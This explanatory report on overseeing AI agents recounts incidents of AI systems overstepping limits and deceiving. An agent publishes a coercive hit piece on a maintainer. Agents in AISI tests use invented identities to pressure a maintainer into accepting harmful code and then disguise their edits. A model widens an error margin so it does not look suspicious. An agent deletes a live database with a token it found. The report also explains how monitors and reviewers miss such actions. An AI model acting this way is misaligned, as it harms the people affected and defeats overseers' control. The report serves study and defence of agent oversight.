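Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change proposed by MJ Rathbun, an agent built on OpenClaw. In February 2026 the agent published an article attacking him. In a post on its research into misaligned agents, Anthropic describes the article as a personalised "hit piece" meant to coerce him into reversing the decision, and calls the case a real-world warning sign.

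Getting its changes accepted is an obvious goal for an agent that contributes code, and replying to a reviewer's objections is a normal way to pursue it. Putting public pressure on the reviewer is a different kind of task, but it needs no unusual permissions, because an agent that is allowed to publish a post about its code can also publish one about a person.

How far the agent set this goal itself depends on its operator's instructions. If the operator had told it to fight publicly for its contributions, the agent was filling in the details of a bad instruction. If the operator had asked only for code, the agent extended the task. The article would look the same either way, so an investigator needs the operator's instructions as well as the agent's output.

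### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In its July 2026 tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access without limiting how they could use it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5.

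| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, but the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

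In the most serious run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test itself had no live monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

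AISI gave the agents the goal of solving the exercise, and they chose deception as a means without anyone telling them to deceive. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Errors in some of the task descriptions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. Those errors can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

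AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Whether the agent knew its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had honestly mistaken a person for a character, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

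1. They took the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the harmful code, and condensed it into a summary, as a harness does during compaction.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet.
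4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the attacks fell to 3 out of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

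The prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts, which is evidence against the agent having made an honest mistake. But the researchers added the prohibition on top of the 16 edits, so the result doesn't show how well it would work alone. It also appeared in a summary of the agent's earlier work, and it might have had more effect in the user's own instructions.

Mythos 5's explanations also favored a conclusion it had reason to prefer. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, all of which supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but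 they lacked access to the training process, which might confirm it.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

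Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own July incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems that its instructions had described as simulated. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when the environment looked more real, and stopped only when given unambiguous evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company it attacked was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7's error looks more like a mistake about its authority, which a clearer instruction might have prevented.

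Anthropic now regrets that in July it inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It calls the conduct in its own incidents misaligned, although it found no goals beyond the assigned task. That conflicts with its earlier list, where misalignment typically meant an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Under AISI's (2026) broader definition, an aligned model also respects the limits people give it, so serious overeagerness is a failure of alignment. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's October assessment of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests found severe overreach and dishonesty.

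### Measuring overeager behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks are. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

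| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
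| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly refused, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly predicted that an attack would fail, so GPT-5.5 might have scored higher with an easier target.

The low scores of the newest Claude models may also understate how often they would misbehave outside a test. Those models often suspected that the exercise was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better because of it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported before the model's release that it overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

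Anthropic got much higher figures for some of the same models in a version of the exercise that had no solution within the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in AISI's exercises. The comparison is loose because the two tests count different actions, but a model's rate of overeager behaviour clearly depends on the task, and impossible tasks may reveal the most about it.

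All of these tests involved cyberattacks with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. However, about half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they step in because of milder overreach.

### Oversight of goals

#### A written scope of authority

A scope statement lists what the agent may decide, what it must ask about and what it must leave alone. For the branches, it could read: "Delete branches on my computer that are part of the main code and more than 90 days old. List old shared branches but don't delete them. Ask about anything else. If you can't finish within these limits, stop and tell me." The last sentence is easy to forget, but it matters because several of the July runs went wrong when the agent couldn't finish the task as intended.

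None of the instructions in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope. The experiments with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 suggest that stating the scope would have helped. But nobody can list every prohibition in advance, and few people would think to forbid an agent from inventing identities and pestering a maintainer. It is safer to list what the agent may do and require it to ask about anything else. Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even an explicit prohibition, so the most serious limits should still be built into the harness.

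#### Plan approval

A specific plan shows how an agent has interpreted a request before it acts. If a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches, the plan "Remove outdated branches" only repeats the request, but "Delete these 12 branches on your computer and leave the 40 on the server" lets the programmer spot a misunderstanding in seconds.

Approving a plan at the start wouldn't have been enough in AISI's tests, because an agent may turn to outsiders only after its planned approach fails. The agent therefore needs new approval before affecting any person or system the plan doesn't mention.

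#### Checking against the request and a list of dangers

A list of dangerous actions catches those that are risky no matter who asks for them. Auto mode has more than twenty default rules of this kind, which cover actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and changing jobs the agent didn't create. Comparing actions with the user's request catches those that are generally harmless but that nobody asked for, and allows risky ones that the user did ask for.

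Anthropic tried showing auto mode's reviewer less and more information before deciding what it should see. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions when it couldn't see the user's messages, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made it worse at spotting overeager actions.

The July incidents support hiding an agent's reasoning from its monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on three of its own incidents, the one that read the agent's reasoning caught two but missed Mythos 5's attack, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's reviewer, which doesn't see the reasoning, would also have blocked only two of the three, so hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution.

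An agent can also set goals for other agents. If the clean-up agent tells a second agent to delete the shared branches, the second agent receives that instruction as though a user had written it, and a reviewer who sees only the second agent's session will think the deletion is authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

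#### A register of self-started runs

When a schedule starts an agent's run, there is no new request to compare the work with. Reviewers can instead compare it with a register that records what somebody agreed to.

| Field | Entry for the branch clean-up |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Delete branches that are part of the main code and over 90 days old |
| Trigger | Mondays at 9:00 |
| Approved by | The programmer, by name |
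| Limits | Only branches on the programmer's computer, at most 20 per run |
| Expiry | After 12 runs, unless the programmer renews it |

The expiry date matters because circumstances change. In the eighth week the team might decide to keep old branches as a record, and the agent would go on deleting them. Small risks also compound over repeated runs, as they do over steps. If each run has a 1% chance of deleting something somebody needs, the chance of at least one such deletion is 11% over 12 runs and 41% over a year of weekly runs. An expiry date forces someone to decide whether the next 12 runs are worth the risk, although it doesn't make any single run safer.

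The harness should refuse scheduled runs that aren't in the register. The agent shouldn't be able to add or renew entries, because it could then approve its own tasks. Auto mode has a related rule that by default blocks an agent from installing scheduled commands.

#### Training agents to ask

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Scoring can discourage an agent from asking. Suppose a task can't be finished within its limits. The agent gets 1 point for finishing and *a* points for stopping to ask. If it oversteps, it finishes with probability *s*, and the grader notices with probability *d* and deducts *L* points. Training favours asking only if:

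*a* > *s* − *d*·*L*

If overstepping works half the time, the grader detects it in a tenth of cases, and the penalty is 2 points, then the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, so an agent that gets nothing for asking will learn to overstep. To prevent this, the developer could give more than 0.3 points for asking, or improve the grader until it detects more than a quarter of cases. But an agent that gets 0.4 points for asking will also learn to ask on legitimate tasks that it expects to finish less than 40% of the time.

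The calculation shows how such an incentive could arise, but not that the incentive caused Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause was training that favours finishing tasks, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it in a separate test.

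Training also has to shape how the agent acts during long tasks. Mythos 5 could already say that the attack was harmful when someone asked, but it needed to ask itself mid-task, without prompting, whether the attack was harmful, when doing so would have meant giving up a promising route.

### Whether means and goals can be separated

A critic could object that every useful agent sets goals for itself. To clean up branches, an agent has to decide to list them, find out who uses them and check that nothing will be lost. There is no obvious point where such subgoals become new goals. The agent can easily go from deleting finished branches to deleting abandoned ones, and then to writing a rule for the team to keep old branches from piling up again.

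One possible test of whether a task is a means or a separate goal is to withdraw the original goal. If the programmer cancels the clean-up, an agent that was listing the branches only for that purpose no longer has any reason to list them. But if it carries on writing the team's rule, that has become a goal of its own.

The test is reasonable, but it classifies some of the worst conduct as harmless. Pressing the maintainer was a means to solving AISI's exercise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. The model was still trying to complete the user's task when it submitted the leaked value and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

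The critic is therefore right that the line between means and goals is blurred, but oversight can depend instead on whether the user authorised the action. Authorisation can also be unclear, as auto mode's misjudgments of consent show, but the user can settle a doubtful case by answering a question. So an agent can choose harmless subgoals freely and ask when a step would affect other people, create a commitment or be hard to undo.

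Goal setting needs a dimension of its own, even though those criteria borrow from reversibility and permission breadth. An agent can stay within its permissions, take only reversible actions, and still spend every Monday on a task that nobody wants.

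## How the dimensions combine and which oversight fits each

Most oversight mechanisms handle one kind of problem well. A spending cap limits what an agent spends if it keeps repeating a weekly task that nobody wants, but it can't restore a deleted file. A backup can, though it won't keep the agent on its assigned task.

### Which mechanism does what

In the table below, "works" means that the mechanism does the job directly, though not perfectly. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

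| Mechanism | Limits the run (task horizon) | Makes effects recoverable (reversibility) | Narrows access (permission breadth) | Gets the work checked (check-ins) | Keeps the agent to its task (goal setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A little | No | No | A little | A little |
| Cap on time, steps or spending | Works | No | No | A little | A little |
| Snapshots, staged writes, delayed deletion | No | Works | No | A little | No |
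| Sandbox | No | A little | Works | No | No |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A little | No | Works | No | No |
| Approval gate | A little | No | No | Works | A little |
| Plan approval | A little | No | No | A little | Works |
| Automatic reviewer that compares actions with the request | No | No | No | Works | Works |
| Review of whole sessions afterwards | No | No | No | Works | A little |
| Register of scheduled runs | A little | No | No | A little | Works |

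Only one oversight measure in the table makes effects properly recoverable, and only two narrow access. A company that keeps adding reviewers improves the dimensions in the last two columns but doesn't change recoverability or access.

Requiring approval more often doesn't reduce what an agent can access. In Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes, the mode determines whether Claude asks before acting, and the sandbox determines what an action can reach once it runs. A script you approve runs with all the agent's access, including access you didn't consider.

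Frequent approval requests can lead to wider permissions, because people get tired of them and write rules to skip them. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

A sandbox gets "a little" for recoverability because you can throw away the files an agent changed inside it, but you can't recall an email the agent sent. Unless the sandbox blocks email, a message can reach somebody else's server, and deleting the sandbox won't remove it from there.

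Written instructions rate no higher than "a little" for any dimension. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file with a gate that blocked forbidden requests whatever the agent decided. Three coding agents, with their own permission prompts switched off, faced traps such as an old route into a service marked "do not use". With the gate in place, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked all 11 requests.

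Counts of three and two are far too small to compare. An error in Dhuri's script also meant that these agents always faced the gate, with or without the file, so the experiment can't show how much the file would have achieved by itself. It does show that the gate worked without the agents' cooperation. The file also made one agent perform worse. One of its rules required a safeguard against duplicate requests, and another required agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex followed the first where the two conflicted, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

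Some oversight mechanisms, such as sandboxing and approval, work better together. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and shows the approver what changed. In one case, a user requested a database migration whose command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. CAPER's approver saw that the trial run shrank the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The median approval time was about the same with the trial run (3.2 seconds) as without it (3.3 seconds). However, a trial run can't show how a request will affect an outside service unless a copy of that service is available for testing.

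### An illustration of expected loss

A simple model shows how the dimensions multiply each other's risks:

expected loss = actions × chance an action is wrong × chance it is not stopped × loss within reach × share that cannot be recovered

| Factor | Invented value | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the run | 200 | Task horizon |
| Chance that an action is wrong | 0.005 | Self-directed goal setting, plus ordinary mistakes |
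| Chance that nothing stops it | 0.5 | Check-in frequency |
| Loss within reach | $10,000 | Permission breadth |
| Share that nobody can recover | 0.1 | Reversibility |

The agent takes one wrong action on average (200 × 0.005), and half of wrong actions get through. Each one that gets through costs $1,000 after recovery, so the expected loss is $500.

Halving any factor halves the loss, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to halve. If a better backup cuts the unrecoverable share from 0.1 to 0.01, the expected loss falls to $50. To get the same result from review alone, the reviewer would have to stop 95% of wrong actions instead of 50%.

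Agents with the same expected loss can carry very different risks. In the example, about 61% of runs lose nothing and the rest lose $1,000 or more. An agent that performs only two actions but can reach $1 million also has an expected loss of $500, with a 0.5% chance of losing at least $100,000. A small business could tolerate the first agent's losses but go bankrupt because of the second's.

#### Why the factors aren't independent

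The formula treats the five factors as separate, but changing one often changes another. For example, longer runs produce more prompts, which increases approval fatigue. In Anthropic's study, testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 prompts.

- A run of 50 actions has an expected loss of 50 × 0.005 × 0.83 × $1,000 = $207.50.
- A run of 200 actions has an expected loss of (50 × 0.83 + 150 × 0.95) × 0.005 × $1,000 = $920.

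The run is four times as long, and the loss is 4.4 times as large. These ratios are close because the testers caught so few wrong actions at the start. The loss grows faster when a reviewer starts out careful and then becomes less so. If someone stops 90% of wrong actions among the first 50 and 30% after that, the expected loss rises from $25 to $550, which is 22 times as much for a run four times as long.

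*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends limiting how much each reviewer has to handle. The organisation running the agents tracks signs of overload, such as approvals per hour and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. When the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The work then takes longer, but the review doesn't get worse.

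Other factors are linked too. An agent that goes beyond its request may search for more credentials, which raises the loss within reach while it runs. Access that allows an agent to delete data may also allow it to delete the backups, which raises the unrecoverable share. Some links reduce the loss instead. An agent can't destroy the same database twice, so the formula overstates the loss from a very long run. The formula is useful for finding the factor to work on first, but not for predicting the actual loss.

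### Safin and Balta's trade-off

Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent acts without people, the fewer things it can viably be allowed to do. With fewer people involved, fewer mistakes get corrected, so the agent is reliable only on work the model can handle alone. Conversely, an agent under close supervision can safely have more power.

For autonomy, the paper uses the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed. For agency, it adds five levels: working only from supplied text, using safe local tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo. Its "agency" therefore covers both permission breadth and reversibility.

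| Configuration | Autonomy | Agency | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | Low | Low | A person supplies a document and copies out the summary | Of negligible use as an agent |
| B. Supertool | Low | High | An official triggers each step, and the agent updates the record or sends the notice | Highly viable |
| C. Autonomous monitor | High | Read-only | An agent scans new legislation and posts briefings | Viable even under strict rules |
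| D. Transformative agent | High | High | An agent completes a whole procurement, writing to official records at every step | Most valuable, hardest to deploy |

They propose six tactics for moving an agent from one position to another.

| Tactic | What it does | Dimension it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Pause at a fixed step | Check-ins |
| Escalation | Lets the agent stop when it is unsure | Check-ins |
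| Multi-agent delegation | Gives a person's part of the work to another agent | Check-ins, by removing one |
| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes tools | Permission breadth |
| Tool fencing | Restricts what a tool will accept or reach | Permission breadth |
| Write staging | Holds a change as a draft | Reversibility |

None of the six limits how long an agent works. Escalation comes closest to dealing with goals, because an agent can stop when a situation falls outside its scope, but only if the agent recognises this.

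One of their examples is an agent that sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails each one to the responsible unit. At first, an expert had to confirm every email. As the sorting improved, the organisation dropped that checkpoint, and now only uncertain cases go to an expert. The team decided against staging the emails because it considered them reversible and expected recipients to notice mistakes. But the emails are only loosely reversible, since nobody can unsend a misdirected one and the organisation relies on a colleague to check it afterwards.

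The trade-off is plausible, and the expected-loss model has the same structure. If nobody reviews the agent, the chance that a wrong action goes through rises from 0.5 to 1, so the loss within reach has to fall from $10,000 to $5,000 to keep the expected loss at $500. But Safin and Balta's curves of equally viable designs are a sketch without measurements, and they say they assume "no formal relationship" between the axes. You therefore can't use the curves to work out how much access to remove when you remove a reviewer. The trade-off also describes only which combinations are sensible. People can still give an unsupervised agent full access, and they sometimes do it by accident.

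### What would have saved the PocketOS database

PocketOS had such an accident when a coding agent found a token and used it to delete the company's live database. Changing any one of four dimensions would probably have prevented the lost weekend.

| Dimension | Single change | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | A limit of one hour or 100 tool calls | No |
| Reversibility | A 48-hour delay on deletions made through the API | Yes |
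| Permission breadth | A token that couldn't delete volumes | Yes |
| Check-in frequency | A person's approval before the deletion, naming the database | Probably |
| Self-directed goal setting | An enforced rule to stop and ask when credentials don't match | Probably |

A shorter task horizon wouldn't have helped because the damage took one request and nine seconds. Nothing in Crane's account suggests the agent had been running for a long time or had lost its instructions, and it quoted some of them afterwards. If Crane had split the job into shorter ones, the agent would still have run into the mismatched credentials in one of them. A limit tight enough to stop the agent before it did the damage would have made it useless for routine work. None of the remedies Crane asks for concerns how long an agent runs.

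The delay would have worked because Crane noticed the deletion quickly. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, when almost all of the 48 hours would have remained. The database might still have gone offline briefly, but Crane could have restored it himself instead of waiting for the company. Railway says it added the delay to its API because of this kind of deletion.

Crane complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because those tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that they limit what the holder can do there. PocketOS wanted the token for managing web domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, a token for the live environment could presumably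 still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed a token that allowed only changes to domains, or one stored where the agent couldn't read it.

For check-ins, the timing and position of the gate matter more than the number of reviews. An hourly review would have come too late to stop the deletion. The agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests, so a gate in the coding tool would have had to detect that this use was dangerous. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one. A gate at Railway would have caught the deletion regardless of which program sent it.

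The agent was already under written rules against this sort of conduct. The one it quoted prohibits destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, which doesn't literally cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A broader rule might have helped, but the agent had already broken the spirit of this one. An automatic reviewer could have stopped the agent when it went looking for a token or when it tried to delete something nobody had mentioned. Such reviewers miss some overeager actions, which is why the table uses the word "probably".

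### When an agent delegates to other agents

Large jobs often use several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, starts subagents and divides the work among them. Each subagent adds actions, and usually one person is still responsible for all of them. If five subagents take 200 actions each, that makes 1,000 actions, so in the expected-loss model the loss is five times that of one subagent, even before the reviewer gets tired.

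#### Permissions that add up

Suppose one subagent can read customer records but can't send anything, and another handles email but can't open the records. If the orchestrator passes text from the first to the second, the pair can email the records to a stranger. The email agent also reads messages from strangers, so together they have all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two keeps apart, although neither agent breaks the rule alone.

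An agent can also get around its own permissions by using another agent's. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that carries out a request for another agent that lacks the permission to do the task itself. In a variant, the requesting agent starts a subagent with the permission it needs. Language models are especially vulnerable because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

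*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. A financial analyst asks for a summary of the liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The orchestrator sends a retrieval agent to collect documents, and a third agent combines them. The retrieval agent can open the deal's main files but not a restricted memo about a possible liability. The system should not fetch the memo through another agent, or leave it out and present the summary as complete. Documents that the analyst may read separately might also reveal something confidential once an agent combines them, and no check on a single file will detect this. Tallam considers that last problem unsolved in general.

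These failures also happen in practice. Tallam reports that on one company's platform, users were supposed to work within a particular workspace. When the software failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently used the user's login, which had wider access. Engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

#### Instructions that look authorised

A subagent treats its parent's instruction as the user's, so it can't tell if the parent has misread the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which the system can verify who sent the instruction, but the action is no longer clearly connected to what the user authorised.

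Auto mode's reviewer checks the task at the handover, then reads everything the subagent did once it finishes, in case a web page or file hijacked it. According to Anthropic, this second check only adds a warning to the result. The warning can keep the parent agent from relying on a bad result, but it comes too late to prevent any damage from the subagent's actions.

Subagents can also inherit their parent agent's permission settings. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, if the parent runs with permission checks bypassed, all its subagents do too, and the developer can't change this for individual subagents. The same applies to auto mode and to the mode that accepts file edits automatically.

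#### Narrowing authority at each step

The usual advice is that a parent agent should pass on less authority than it has. For example, a subagent that only has to summarise a folder shouldn't inherit permission to change it. Some access tokens make this practical because the holder can add restrictions before passing them on, such as a single task, a time limit or a maximum number of uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that the advice rests on a few early sources. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that an agent that is good at a task may still be a poor judge of which other agents to trust, so it may need separate limits on the authority it can pass on, or an outside check before it passes any on.

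Agents also have to lose authority promptly when someone withdraws a permission. If an agent takes ten actions a second, a credential that stays valid for 60 seconds after the withdrawal allows up to 600 more actions. One that expires after five actions allows at most five, however fast the agent works, which is why Tallam favours counting actions.

Stopping the orchestrator may leave its subagents running without the operator noticing. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every subagent, and that each subagent also have a time limit in case the signal fails.

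### Five controls or one setting

Separate controls take work to maintain. A company with 20 agents and five controls for each has 100 settings, and a new tool can make several of them out of date. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring. People who find this tedious may turn the sandbox off.

Separate controls also tend to have separate owners. In the PocketOS case, Railway decided how deletion worked, Cursor supplied the agent's guardrails, and Crane created and stored the token. Crane blamed the two vendors, while Railway pointed to the token's broad permissions but conceded that its own design had encouraged them. Ownership can also be split within one company, where the database team manages backups, the security team issues credentials, and the agent's user approves its actions. Each may assume that someone else's control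 will catch a mistake.

A good default avoids much of this. Claude Code users get auto mode without configuring anything. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health switched all 550 employees to auto mode and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Another customer, Gusto, adopted it because engineers tired of permission prompts were moving towards bypassing all the checks. These are a vendor's success stories, but a moderate control that people leave on does protect them better than a strict one they turn off.

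The default still covers only part of the table. Auto mode checks actions and compares them with the request, but it doesn't create a backup or narrow a token's permissions. In Anthropic's experiment it missed 11% of dangerous commands. If 0.11 replaces the expected-loss model's 0.5 chance that nothing stops a wrong action, the loss falls from $500 to $110. Adding the better backup reduces it to $11. To get the same reduction by improving the reviewer alone, Anthropic would have to cut its misses from 11% to about 1%. So once a company has a reasonable default, its next effort is probably better spent on backups and credentials than on more review.

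Presets can make that manageable. Anthropic's guide lists common setups, each pairing a goal with the settings and isolation it needs. A company could do the same for all five dimensions. If a user chose "overnight research", the agent would have read-only access, an eight-hour limit and no ability to send messages, and someone would review its work in the morning. One named person should be responsible for the whole preset, including the parts that other teams run.

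## How autonomy can be measured, declared and required by law

Presets record how a company wants its agents to run, but an agent may run differently once users change its settings or developers update it. Someone can check how it runs by reading its code, studying records of what it did, or collecting what its developer has published.

### Code inspection

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents without running them, which takes few resources and can't cause harm. They read the orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes text between models, tools and people. All the programs they chose use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents. Many of AutoGen's settings affect oversight, so a rater can base scores on them.

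| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up in advance | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | A container (a sealed-off part of the computer) with further limits, for example on internet access | A container | The computer itself, with internet access |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence | A flexible sequence with a limit on rounds | No limit |
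| Human in the loop | Always asks the user | Asks about ending the run | Never asks |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. The lowest score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will wait for approval. A container protects the computer it runs on, but AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default, so an agent inside one could still affect outside services.

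Three researchers scored ten applications and settled on a consensus. To see how consistently they had applied the criteria, they calculated Fleiss' kappa, which compares the raters' actual agreement *P* with the agreement *Pₑ* that chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

If chance alone produced 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that the raters agreed 58% of the time, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean about 80%.

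| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Agreement was weakest on actions, which matter a great deal for permission breadth. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't list everything an agent can do.

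The separate scores are worth keeping because one application can be more autonomous than another on some attributes and less autonomous on others. For example, GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code outside a container with no limit on rounds. AutoTx never consults its user, but it uses preset tools, runs in a container and has a limit on rounds.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, with exceptions such as Composio, which consistently ran code outside the container. Their own scores seem to conflict with this conclusion. AutoGen runs code in a container by default, yet seven of the ten applications got the highest score for environment. Ten applications are too few to establish how much defaults matter.

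The method doesn't score reversibility, and it leaves goals out because they depend on the model and the request. It also can't detect an access token that someone has left in a file. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact, which they consider crucial for judging autonomy. Cihon and colleagues themselves acknowledge that they can't say whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

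### Usage records

Usage records show what agents did after release. Besides tracking approvals and interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic studied its public API, through which other companies run Claude in their own agents. It had Claude score a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

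| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of a computer system | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Showing patient records to a user who requests them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The health checks and the backdoors have the same autonomy score but very different risks. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

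According to Claude's classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

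#### What a single call hides

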